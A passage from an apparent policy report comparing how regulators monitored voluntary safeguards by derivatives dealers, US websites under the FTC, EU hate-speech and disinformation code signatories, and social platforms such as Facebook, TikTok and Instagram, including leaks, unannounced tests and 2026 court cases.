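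Some of the early progress came from a one-off clean-up, in which staff from pairs of firms sat in a room and worked through their trades until nearly all matched. The more lasting changes concerned new trades. The share that dealers confirmed electronically rose from 46% to 85%. Dealers also signed a protocol requiring customers to get consent before transferring a trade, and promised to answer requests within two hours. About 2,000 market participants had joined the protocol by the end of November 2005. Unconfirmed transfers more than 30 days old fell from about 39,500 to 940.

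The dealers supplied the data, but they did not control how others used it. Regulators specified what they needed to know, and the dealers agreed on a common format. Each dealer sent its figures every month to its own regulator and to Markit, a data company, which calculated totals and averages for everyone. A regulator could therefore see whether a dealer was falling behind its competitors, and could check its records during an examination. This oversight made the figures more trustworthy than ordinary self-reported results, though less independently verified than fully audited ones.

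### The relapse of 2007

The improvement only partly lasted. By March 2007 the number of trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days had risen to 11,940, a modest setback given that four more dealers were reporting by then and monthly trading had grown by more than 80%. A worse setback followed that summer. Euromoney's *Credit derivatives* reports that a surge of trading in July led to a new jump in unconfirmed trades and renewed regulators' concern.

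Finextra's *back offices buckle under otc volume surge* reports an average backlog of about 13,000 trades per dealer between June and August 2007. Dividing GAO's totals by 14 gives roughly comparable figures for the earlier dates, if Finextra's averages also include trades of every age.

| Period | Unconfirmed trades per dealer | Monthly trades per dealer | Backlog as a share of a month's trading |
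|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 11,000 | 9,300 | 118% |
| October 2006 | 2,700 | 13,600 | 20% |
| June to August 2007 | 13,000 | 25,000 | 52% |
| January to March 2008 | 7,000 | 25,000 | 28% |

The backlog was larger in the summer of 2007 than when the New York Fed intervened, but less than half as large relative to trading. It shrank again by early 2008, although trading was nearly as heavy. The deterioration over 2007 as a whole was smaller. *Isda AGM*, a Risk.net article, reports an ISDA survey in which the average backlog in credit derivatives rose from 5.5 days' worth of business in 2006 to 6.6 days in 2007. The dealers had made a real and partly lasting improvement, but their systems still could not cope with a sudden rush of trades, which is when accurate records matter most.

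### Why the dealers did better here

Much of the harm from this problem would have fallen on the dealers themselves, as with accidents at chemical plants. A dealer that did not know who was on the other side of its trades could pay the wrong firm or end up in court over the terms. Yet self-interest had not been enough between 2002 and 2005, when ISDA tried to change transfer practices without a joint push from regulators. Dealers and other market participants told GAO that the regulators' involvement was instrumental because it persuaded reluctant customers to join the protocol and brought automation sooner.

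The regulators also had more leverage than the word "voluntary" suggests. No law set a deadline for confirming these trades, and no single agency oversaw all 14 dealers, but every dealer at the meeting had at least one supervisor there that could inspect its operations and question it. For the five investment banks, this supervision depended partly on the SEC's voluntary programme, which failed at its larger task but did enable SEC staff to discover how bad the backlog was.

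The 14 dealers were few enough to meet in one room and important enough to impose changes on their customers. They could also measure the backlog directly by counting unconfirmed trades every month. By contrast, the 1995 agreement had produced reports without any result by which to judge them, and the SEC's programme had relied on estimates of risk that proved badly wrong.

Regulators then tried the same method on derivatives linked to shares, with less immediate success. In November 2006, 17 dealers promised to cut the old backlog by a quarter by the end of January. They met that target, but the number of trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days rose from about 31,000 in November to 43,000 in March. These contracts were less standardised, so firms still processed most of them by hand and could not keep up as trading grew. The ISDA survey suggests they made progress later, as the average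 backlog fell from 21 days' business in 2006 to 13.3 in 2007. Targets and shared data evidently worked best where firms already had a technical solution they could adopt together.

A law would have added less in this case than in the other two, at least at first. Regulators obtained most of what they wanted within a year, faster than Congress usually passes a bill. A binding rule would have done more to make those gains last, because it could have required dealers to keep enough capacity for a surge. In 2012 the CFTC codified the practice by setting legal deadlines for confirming such trades.

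Lawmakers also had to be careful not to overstate the success. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Leadership Releases GAO Report* (2007) records that the committee's leaders praised the progress but said more needed to be done. GAO had examined only the operational risks of credit derivatives, not whether they endangered the wider financial system. Between the end of 2001 and the end of 2006, the face value of outstanding credit default swaps rose from nearly $1 trillion to over $34 trillion. Faster paperwork made it clearer who owed what to whom, but it did not limit how much a firm such as AIG could promise to pay.

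## Government monitoring of online platforms' voluntary codes

The New York Fed could tell whether derivatives dealers were keeping their promises because every dealer counted unconfirmed trades the same way each month. Public bodies have tried something similar online, checking companies' voluntary measures repeatedly over several years. Repeated checks are valuable because they can show whether firms keep up their efforts once lawmakers lose interest or have already decided to act.

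### Privacy promises on American websites

In the 1990s no general US law limited what a commercial website could do with its visitors' personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) encouraged companies to protect privacy voluntarily and judged them by four principles. A site should tell visitors what it collects (notice), let them decide how it uses the data (choice), let them see what it holds about them (access) and keep the data safe (security).

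In 1998 the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 websites in six samples, including one of 674 sites that it said represented US commercial sites as a whole. More than 85% of all the sites surveyed collected personal information. In the representative sample, only 14% of sites gave any notice of what they did with such information, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy.

Companies could have known about the FTC's privacy policy survey in advance because FindLaw published its selection plan, which included the 100 most visited sites and 200 from a children's directory. Any policy a company hurriedly posted in response would have been visible to all visitors, not just inspectors. The results were poor even though such policies would have improved them.

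Billy Tauzin, a House subcommittee chairman, told the industry to write its own privacy guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you", the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights* reported. Congress passed a law on children's data four months after the FTC's report. For adults, the industry offered self-regulation. The FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999) covers the industry's two main efforts: the Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition that wrote guidelines for its members, and seal programmes, which let a site display a badge if it agreed to follow privacy rules.

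The industry soon had a much better figure to cite. In March 1999 Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown University, found that 65.7% of sites posted some statement about their information practices. The increase from 14% in 1998 is exaggerated, because Culnan studied the busy sites that accounted for nearly all consumer traffic, while the 1998 sample also included obscure ones. The busy sites arguably mattered more, but only 10% of those in Culnan's survey even touched on all four principles, according to FTC (2000) testimony. A majority of the commissioners still recommended giving self-regulation more time.

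For its 2000 survey, the FTC checked a random sample of busy sites and, separately, every site in a group of the most popular. In the random sample, 97% collected information that could identify a visitor. Of those, 62% posted a privacy policy and 20% addressed all four principles, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*. The share addressing all four had roughly doubled in a year, but in the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), three of the five commissioners still asked Congress for a law. One of them was Robert Pitofsky, who had made the official case for self-regulation two years earlier.

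Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, arguing that by the majority's reasoning, no numbers could be high enough to count as success. He also thought the low figures for access and security reflected real difficulties in putting those principles into practice, and he cited reports that companies were abandoning children's services to avoid the new children's privacy rules.

Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, favoured a narrower law on disclosure. In the FTC's *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he warned that the rising number of sites that mentioned privacy did not mean consumers were better informed. A mere mention could lead visitors to think a site protected them well when it did not. The surveys were good evidence that privacy policies existed, which anyone could check, but little evidence of their effect, because the FTC's staff read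 what companies had written and did not test what they did with the data.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in a law when they discussed the report that May, but Congress passed no general privacy statute. In October 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for one and promised instead to devote 50 percent more resources to enforcing existing law. Muris pointed to a 1999 financial law under which banks had sent customers barely comprehensible privacy notices, showing that disclosures required by statute can fail to inform people.

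The existing law was the general ban on deceptive business practices, which applies online too. No federal statute required most websites to post a privacy policy, but if a company posts one, the FTC can treat any false claim in it as deceptive if the claim is likely to affect what a reasonable customer does. In 1998 the FTC used this power against GeoCities, alleging that the web-hosting company had misled members about how it used their personal information. GeoCities settled without admitting wrongdoing.

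Such a settlement usually produces an order with specific duties, and breaking the order can be expensive. Facebook's voluntary privacy promises to its users led to enforceable duties only after the FTC charged it with breaking them and the company settled in 2011. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the resulting order.

The mechanism has a gap, because a company that makes no promises cannot be punished for breaking them, and one that makes only vague promises runs little risk. Pressing companies to publish policies while punishing false ones therefore gives their lawyers a reason to commit them to very little. A 2003 California law closed part of this gap by requiring commercial sites that collect Californians' personal information to post a policy and follow it. In 2012 the FTC again called for general federal privacy legislation, but Congress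 had not passed any by 2025.

### The EU code on illegal hate speech

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code of conduct with the European Commission, the EU's executive. They promised to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the content where necessary. EU countries had already agreed to criminalize incitement to racist violence or hatred, so the code mainly concerned how companies dealt with posts that were already illegal. By 2019 its signatories had 96% of the relevant European market, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019). Market share is only a rough guide to coverage, because extremists may prefer small platforms that never signed.

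The Commission arranged regular tests, each lasting about six weeks, in which organisations that specialise in hate speech, most of them charities, looked for posts they considered illegal, reported them and recorded what the companies did. They usually reported a post first as ordinary users. If nothing happened, some tried again through channels for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose expertise the platforms recognise. The first test involved 12 organisations and 600 notices in nine countries. By 2022, 36 organisations were sending 3,634 notices from 21 countries.

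| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The European Commission (2016) described its first speed figure as a share of the responses received, so it may not be strictly comparable with later ones. The improvement up to 2020 is still too large to dismiss. Facebook's removal rate rose from 28% to 80% in the early rounds.

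The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that all the large platforms except TikTok reviewed a smaller share of notices within a day in 2022 than in 2021. Every company still met the code's standard, because it required them to review only a majority of notices in that time. The share reviewed within a day could therefore fall by 26 percentage points over two rounds of monitoring without any company breaking its commitment.

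Changes in removal rates are harder to interpret, because the overall figure depends on which platforms organisations send their notices to. In 2022 they sent 1,097 to Twitter, which removed 45% of the reported content, and 423 to YouTube, which removed 90%. If they had sent 423 to Twitter and 1,097 to YouTube, and each platform had removed the same percentage, the overall rate would have been about 8 percentage points higher, roughly equal to its 2020 level.

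A removal rate of 100% would not be ideal either, because it would mean deleting some lawful speech. The companies sometimes disagreed when a specialist organisation reported a post as illegal or against their rules, and Facebook disputed 15.5% of the cases it received in 2022.

### Did the platforms know they were being tested?

The Commission gave companies a broad timeframe for its tests but not the exact dates. For *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, Michalon (2025) interviewed participants who believed that companies could also recognise a test from unusual patterns of reporting. One said that in the companies' European offices "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the testing period. A Commission official conceded that companies probably knew when they were being tested, but doubted that knowing affected how they treated hate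 speech.

The organisations checked this by running their own tests without warning the companies. In the first test, in May and June 2019, platforms removed 70.6% of the reported content, only about one percentage point less than in the preceding official round. *The Outliers* (Berecz, 2019) adds results from three countries left out of that figure. In Poland, Facebook removed none of 52 reported comments. In Greece, three platforms together left up 34 of 36 reported items. The samples were small, but they suggest that platforms can fail almost completely in some countries even when the European average is respectable.

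Platforms removed 71% of reported content in an official monitoring round but 58% in an unannounced one a month later, in early 2020, according to the *Monitoring Report* (2020) by INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate. The comparison is imperfect because the unannounced round covered nine countries and included an unusually large number of homophobic posts from Croatia and Latvia, where gay rights were in the news.

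*INACH Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022) compared an official monitoring round with an unannounced one that began ten days later. Facebook removed 61% of reported content in both, and removal rates on Twitter and Instagram differed by less than 4 percentage points. But YouTube removed 92% in the official round and 37% in the unannounced one. YouTube had also done much worse in the two earlier unannounced tests.

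The suspicion that platforms behaved well only when watched is therefore much better supported for YouTube than for platforms in general. Even for YouTube, the unannounced samples were small and came from fewer countries. A public body could have got a firmer answer by randomly assigning similar notices to announced and unannounced weeks.

### The revised hate-speech code

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on how online services handle illegal content and other risks, took effect for the largest platforms in 2023. In January 2025 the Commission and national regulators recognised a revised hate-speech code under it. Signing is still voluntary, but very large platforms that sign can use the code to help show that they are meeting their legal duty to reduce risks. Independent auditors check their compliance every year.

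The first test of the revised code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. Platforms reviewed 57.7% of notices within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the reported content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). These percentages are lower than in 2022, but the European Commission warns in *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) that the method has changed too much to compare them with earlier rounds. The code still requires platforms to review only half of notices within 24 hours.

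The companies also disputed many notices or classed them as errors, often because the organisations had used the wrong reporting channel. TikTok, for example, counted 241 of its 362 notices as valid. Excluding a misdirected notice may be fair to the company, but an ordinary user could make the same mistake, and the harmful post would stay up.

Removal had become harder to define. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) describes platforms blocking a post in one country while leaving it visible elsewhere, or limiting how many people saw it. Blocking a post in one country may be enough to comply with that country's law, but monitoring organisations could not always tell whether the post had disappeared everywhere.

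The official average can also hide how platforms handle ordinary users' reports. In Slovakia, the organisation digiQ found that platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content it reported through specialist channels. When digiQ used the normal legal reporting procedure, Facebook's median assessment time was 41 days, according to *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* (INACH). TikTok's median was half an hour, which would be excellent by a standard based on speed alone, but it left nearly 80% of the content up.

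### The EU disinformation code

The disinformation code, which online platforms and advertisers first signed in 2018, had much weaker monitoring. The companies collected and reported their own data, and nobody regularly tested them with a sample of posts. When the Commission assessed the code in 2020, it found that companies lacked shared definitions and common indicators, and that their reports often gave too little detail about individual countries. Regulators could see how many accounts or advertisements a company had removed, but not what share of the problem that represented.

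A stronger version of the code followed in 2022, with 128 specific measures, more detailed reporting and a wider group of signatories that included fact-checkers and researchers. The EU complained that Twitter's first report was "short of data", The Verge Today reported. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the code in May 2023 and stopped reporting under it, but researchers at the company TrustLab still included it in a comparison of disinformation on several platforms. Outside measures can continue after a company withdraws, so they are more useful than a company's own reports for judging durability.

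The code's main crisis came in early 2025, just before it acquired legal weight. Platforms reduced their commitments by 31%, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, with major cuts in fact-checking, transparency about political advertising and support for researchers. In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators recognised the code under the DSA, with effect from July. Independent auditors would then check each year whether very large platforms were keeping their promises under the code.

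Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments because they did not suit its services. Microsoft also withdrew from the fact-checking measures, calling them disproportionate to its platforms' risks. Democracy Reporting International argued that this was inconsistent with the risk assessment by LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. It also judged most of the platforms' explanations vague or insufficient.

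There is a reasonable case for letting companies drop measures that do not suit their services, since disinformation is often legal and experts disagree about which remedies work. But a company that drops a measure and remains a signatory still gets some credit for belonging. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) complained that platforms were abandoning commitments they had long ignored while still presenting themselves as active members. EFCSN represents European fact-checkers, some of whom earn money from platforms, so it has an interest in these commitments surviving. But its point about membership is sound, because a count of signatories would not have shown that platforms were abandoning their commitments.

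In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and others published their first reports since the code's recognition under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). That July, *Accountability in name only* (2026) compared platforms' reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and found that the companies' claims of support did not match the fact-checkers' experience. Such a survey can test a company's claim to work closely with fact-checkers, but they have a stake in the programme, and their answers can't measure how much disinformation users saw. The campaign group EU DisinfoLab (2026) doubts that any voluntary code can fix problems rooted in the platforms' business models, and fears that work on the code diverts effort from enforcing the DSA.

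Signatories can still withdraw from the disinformation code, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), but platforms cannot opt out of the DSA. X, formerly Twitter, had left the code, which covers advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. In December 2025 the Commission still fined X €120 million under the DSA for failings in the same areas, including a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access.

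### Whether the regulatory threat explains the results

In the economic model, voluntary effort rises and falls with the threat of regulation. Effort might also fall once a law becomes certain, because voluntary action can no longer prevent the law. Some of the evidence fits this account.

| Programme and period | Regulatory threat | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| US websites, 1998–2000 | Rising, with explicit warnings from Congress | More sites posted privacy statements |
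| US websites, after 2001 | Lower, once the FTC stopped asking for a general law | Unknown, as the FTC's survey series had ended |
| EU hate speech, 2016–2019 | High, with a German law in 2017 and warnings from the Commission | Reviewed notices faster and removed more |
| EU hate speech, 2020–2022 | A binding EU law proposed, then agreed | Reviewed notices more slowly |
| EU disinformation, early 2025 | Commitments about to face audits under the DSA | Dropped 31% of their commitments |

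The rise in hate-speech removals can't all be credited to the voluntary code. In 2017 Germany passed a law that generally required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures in handling illegal content. It came into force in October, shortly before the monitoring round in which the share of notices reviewed within a day rose from 51% to 81%. Companies may have hired moderators to meet the German deadline and used the same systems elsewhere. The Commission was also threatening further rules. Commissioner Věra Jourová warned that the good results of 2019 didn't mean "the companies are off the hook", according to IAPP's *Monitoring report finds tech companies responding to flagged content*.

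The decline after the 2020 peak also has several possible causes. The organisations gathered the data for that peak in November and December 2019. Before the next round, in 2021, the pandemic disrupted moderators' work and the Commission proposed the DSA. EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on the DSA in April 2022, during the seventh round. Companies may have been short of moderators, or they may have cared less about an old code that the DSA would soon overshadow. Musk's purchase of Twitter doesn't explain the 2022 results, because it happened months after that round ended.

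A coming law does not always reduce voluntary effort. British banks, for example, seem to have strengthened their fraud controls before the refund rule took effect. A coming law probably encourages firms to act early when they will have to pay for continued harm and can lower that cost by preparing. They have less reason to act early when preparing will make little difference to what they owe.

The disinformation code and the FTC's approach carry a different risk. Firms have a reason to keep promises that can be enforced, but also a reason to promise less. Lawmakers should set minimum commitments before giving a voluntary code legal force, or firms may shrink the code before anyone can enforce it. The timing of companies' retreat from the disinformation code in 2025 fits this explanation but does not prove it. Political hostility to fact-checking was also growing in the United States, and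 companies did not retreat from the hate-speech code in the same way when it gained similar legal status.

How long a company keeps a promise also depends on what it costs to keep. Leaving a posted privacy policy up costs almost nothing, but reviewing thousands of notices a day requires staff, whom managers can cut to save money. Lawmakers should therefore worry more about whether a safeguard will last when it depends on continued spending than when a company pays for it once.

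None of the three programmes had a comparison group of similar firms that faced no regulatory threat, so their data can't separate the effect of the threat from that of other changes. Monitoring also lapsed when it would have been especially useful. The FTC ran no further survey in its series after dropping its call for a law, and the Commission held no official hate-speech round in 2023 or 2024, just as the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms. The Commission then resumed testing with a different method. Using both the old and new methods in one round would have shown how much of the difference in results came from the companies and how much from the test.

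## Platforms' safety figures against internal documents and outside tests

The organisations that tested platforms under the EU hate-speech code could see what happened to the posts they reported, but not how much hate speech went unreported, because only the companies had that data. Since 2021 the public has learned more about what platforms measured internally, first from a Facebook employee's leak and then from lawsuits by US states. Researchers have also set up test accounts to check whether safety tools work as advertised.

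### Facebook's hate-speech figures

For years Facebook's most prominent figure on hate speech was its proactive rate. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) defines this as the share of removed hate speech that the company found before any user reported it. The first published rate, for the last quarter of 2017, was 23.6%. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited a rate of 94% to Congress in 2020, and by 2021 it was about 97%.

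The increase was an achievement, since in 2017 Facebook acted on most of the offending posts only after users had seen and reported them. But the rate leaves out every post the company missed, as in the invented example of the platform with 10,000 harmful posts. The rate is also easy to misread. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), carrying a Washington Post investigation, mistakenly described the 94% as the share of detected hate speech that Facebook removes.

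Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, disclosed the internal estimates. CNN (2021) reported that she photographed documents on her computer screen, gave them to regulators and the Wall Street Journal, and filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. One complaint, according to The Wire, included an estimate that Facebook acted on only 3–5% of hate speech. In a September 2019 post that Gizmodo reproduced, an employee put the share at about 2% and thought it unlikely to rise much without a major change in strategy.

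These estimates are compatible with the public 97%, which is a share of removed posts only. The internal figure is less certain because accounts differ on what it measures. The Wire gives 3–5% as a share of hate speech, but OODA Loop describes it as a share of the views that hate speech received. Counted by views, removing one post that 10,000 people saw matters as much as removing 1,000 posts that ten people each saw. On either reading, Facebook's staff thought the company was missing most hate speech, which few people would have guessed from the 97%.

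In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), the company's vice president of integrity, replied that critics were looking at the wrong measure. He argued that the most important one is prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of hate speech. He put it at 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000, after it fell by almost half in three quarters. He added that Facebook's technology also limits how widely some posts spread, which a count of removals does not measure.

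Prevalence is a much better measure than the proactive rate. Facebook estimates it by sampling views and having reviewers judge the content, so it includes posts that the company's systems missed. A company can't lower its prevalence figure by ignoring users' reports, and posts that nobody views don't raise it.

The internal estimate supports part of Rosen's argument. Prevalence fell from about 10 views in 10,000 to 5. If removals prevented only 5% of the views that hate speech would otherwise have had, prevalence without them would have been about 5.3, so most of the fall must have had another cause. Facebook may have limited the spread of hateful posts, as Rosen said, but users may also have posted less hate speech, or reviewers may have judged it differently.

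An average can still hide large differences between users. At a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who sees 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days. If all of it reached the same 5% of users, each of them would see it about twice a day. A worldwide average can also hide poor results in particular countries. The Wire cites an internal breakdown implying that 87% of Facebook's resources against misinformation went to the United States, although the US and Canada together had only about 10% of its daily users.

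Prevalence is also self-reported. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, published an assessment by the accounting firm EY, which found that Meta had calculated its figures fairly according to its own criteria. This makes arithmetic errors or invented numbers unlikely, but Meta still decided what counted as hate speech. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still covers both prevalence and the proactive rate. A lawmaker who hears the proactive rate should ask for prevalence instead, broken down by country and age group.

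### TikTok's 60-minute limit

In March 2023 TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, though a teenager who reached it could enter a passcode and continue watching. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, cited the limit to a House committee later that month.

TikTok had tested the prompt and found that teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, about 1.4%, according to a complaint by Kentucky's attorney general. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* adds that, according to Kentucky, TikTok judged the feature by three measures, which did not include reducing teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

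Kentucky also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" of the 60-minute limit if it cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, which would have meant an average below about 98 minutes. One executive called the time-limit tools a good talking point, according to Connecticut Public's (2024) account of the complaint.

These details became public because Kentucky failed to redact its complaint properly, and journalists could read the blacked-out passages, according to Allyn (2024), a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR. Kentucky was one of 14 states whose attorneys general had investigated TikTok for two years and subpoenaed its internal messages and studies. *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), NPR's account published by OPB, gives the same figures for the experiment. TikTok replied that the complaint picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. It also listed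 default time limits among the safeguards it had voluntarily introduced.

More context could change how we read the talk of media coverage, since a team launching a feature may have publicity goals while colleagues elsewhere in the company worry about overuse. It is much harder to see how context could change what we conclude from the experiment. The best case for the tool is that an average can hide a large benefit to a few people. If 3% of teenagers cut their use by 50 minutes and everyone else ignored the prompt, the average would fall by 1.5 minutes. The tool might be worth keeping for those teenagers, but it would still be a poor reason to tell Congress that the company had teenagers' overuse under control.

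### Instagram's Teen Accounts

Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024, a day before a House committee voted on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make platforms protect minors. The accounts automatically restrict what teenagers see and who can contact them.

A year later, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) compared Meta's promises with how its safety tools performed. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, produced the report with other child-safety groups, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar, and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research team at New York University and Northeastern University. Béjar tried the tools on test accounts in March 2025, and the academics worked with him to verify the results that June and July.

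| Rating | Tools | Share of the 47 tested |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as described | 8 | 17% |
| Worked with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |

The tools that worked included a quiet mode that silences notifications at night and a requirement that parents approve changes to a child's settings. Some failures were basic. According to the Reuters reporter Horwitz, the testers easily got around blocks on searches for self-harm content, and a feature meant to steer teenagers away from bingeing on such content never appeared. A filter for bullying messages did not react even to phrases from Meta's press release promoting it.

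Meta told the BBC that the report "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts to empower parents and protect teens", in a statement quoted in Overturned's *Instagram's Teen Accounts are Sugar Pills for Parents, not Safety for Kids*. The company also said that teenagers with Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

The testers did not check those claims, which are about harm to real teenagers. Both sides could be right, because the ratings gave every tool the same weight, and one default setting that stops strangers from messaging teenagers could prevent more harm than 20 obscure filters. The 64% is still strong evidence against accepting a long list of safety features as proof of safety, though it does not estimate how much harm gets through. Meta's general complaint of misrepresentation does not explain why its bullying filter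 missed Meta's own examples.

The testers had an interest in the result, since the groups used it to call on Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. A later study suggests that Instagram's results were not unusual. It covered 86 child-safety features on four platforms and counted a feature as a failure if it did not work or if a child could not realistically use it. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, 51 failed and 35 passed. On Snapchat, for example, adult accounts could find and message teenagers without restriction. The overall pass rate of 41% is not far from the 36% of Instagram tools that worked at least partly in 2025.

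### What the 2026 trials decided

Several lawsuits over harm to young users reached court in 2026. They produced two jury verdicts, a judge's ruling and a very large settlement, but only the New Mexico case led to clear findings about what Meta had told the public.

| Case | Result | What it decided about safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found both liable, $6 million | Little, because the case centred on addictive design |
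| New Mexico against Meta, jury trial | $375 million penalty | Meta made false or misleading statements |
| New Mexico against Meta, trial before a judge | $567 million and new safeguards | Meta's published reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users |
| States against Meta, Oakland | Proposed settlement of up to $17.1 billion | Nothing, because the trial ended before a verdict |

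MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the verdict there. Meta appealed the following month.

In New Mexico, jurors considered specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, by the head of Instagram and by Meta's global head of safety. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reports that the state also gave jurors a checklist of facts it accused Meta of hiding, such as its trouble keeping children under 13 off its platforms. Meta's lawyers answered that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material, though some gets through.

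The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known, rather than how many statements were false. The jury found that Meta misled young users, but that doesn't mean any particular percentage Meta published was wrong.

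In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that the reports in which Meta publishes its prevalence figures were insufficient to disclose the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations. One problem was that few people would see them. Users received no link when they signed up, and to reach the reports in the app they had to go through a menu, a help page and a button for the community guidelines.

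An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, also testified that the reports measured Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems were. That criticism fits the proactive rate better than prevalence, which includes undetected posts. But prevalence covers only content that breaks Meta's rules, and much of the case was about compulsive use and contact between adults and children.

In an internal presentation in August 2022, Meta staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. An internal document from June 2019 on inappropriate contact with children recorded that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The prevalence figures Meta published were all accurate, but they included neither finding.

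Biedscheid also ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, a legal term for an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole community. This part of the decision is more open to dispute. Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental health problems. The judge considered their approach too restrictive and preferred that of the state's experts, who weighed all the evidence together. He accepted that other companies shared the blame and that criminals who commit sextortion, threatening to expose sexual images of a victim, mainly use Snapchat. His order limits New Mexico users under 18 to 90 hours a month but sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS News.

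PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) describes a jury's much larger award against Meta in the state that October. That award was for deceiving users about privacy, so it is not evidence about child safety.

Announcing the Oakland settlement, Virginia's attorney general said Meta had "intentionally deceived the public" for years, but the jury never decided whether that was true. Meta described the agreement as building on its "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens" (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Snap, YouTube and TikTok had earlier settled the first case brought by a school district without a trial.

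The settlement is more useful for showing what binding terms can add to voluntary safeguards. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the main terms, which still needed court approval when the states announced them. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent could lift, whereas teenagers on TikTok could dismiss its limit themselves by entering a passcode. Meta would also have to keep its existing protections for teenagers, which it had been free to drop, and stop making misleading statements about its safety features.

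The weakness is that the terms bind only Meta. The states tried to address this by making about $5 billion of the total depend on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and making payments of their own. If those companies did so, the daily limit for Meta's young users would also fall to one hour. Meta has a commercial reason to want its rivals to accept the same limits, much like the firm in Denicolò's model that gains from a rule its competitors find harder to meet.

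### A ban that outside researchers found effective

In 2015 Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities, banned several of them for harassment, including one devoted to insulting fat people and another to racism against black people. Critics expected the members to take their abuse to other parts of the site.

Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues tested this in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017). They compiled a list of hateful words typical of the two communities, then counted how often former members used those words elsewhere on Reddit before and after the ban. To allow for other changes on the site, they compared these members with similar users whose communities had not been banned. Many members of the banned communities left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of the listed words by at least 80%, and hate speech did not increase significantly in the communities they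 moved to.

The comparison group makes this much better evidence than a count of banned communities would have been. The researchers also did not depend on Reddit for their figures, because comments on the site were public. But their word list would have missed people who switched to new insults, and they measured only what happened on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2021 that two other communities became less active after Reddit's restrictions drove them to their own websites, but that members of one showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation.

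Reddit could fairly have told lawmakers that its ban reduced abuse on its own site, but would have had much less reason to claim that the ban reduced hatred across the internet.

### What leaks and adversarial tests cannot show

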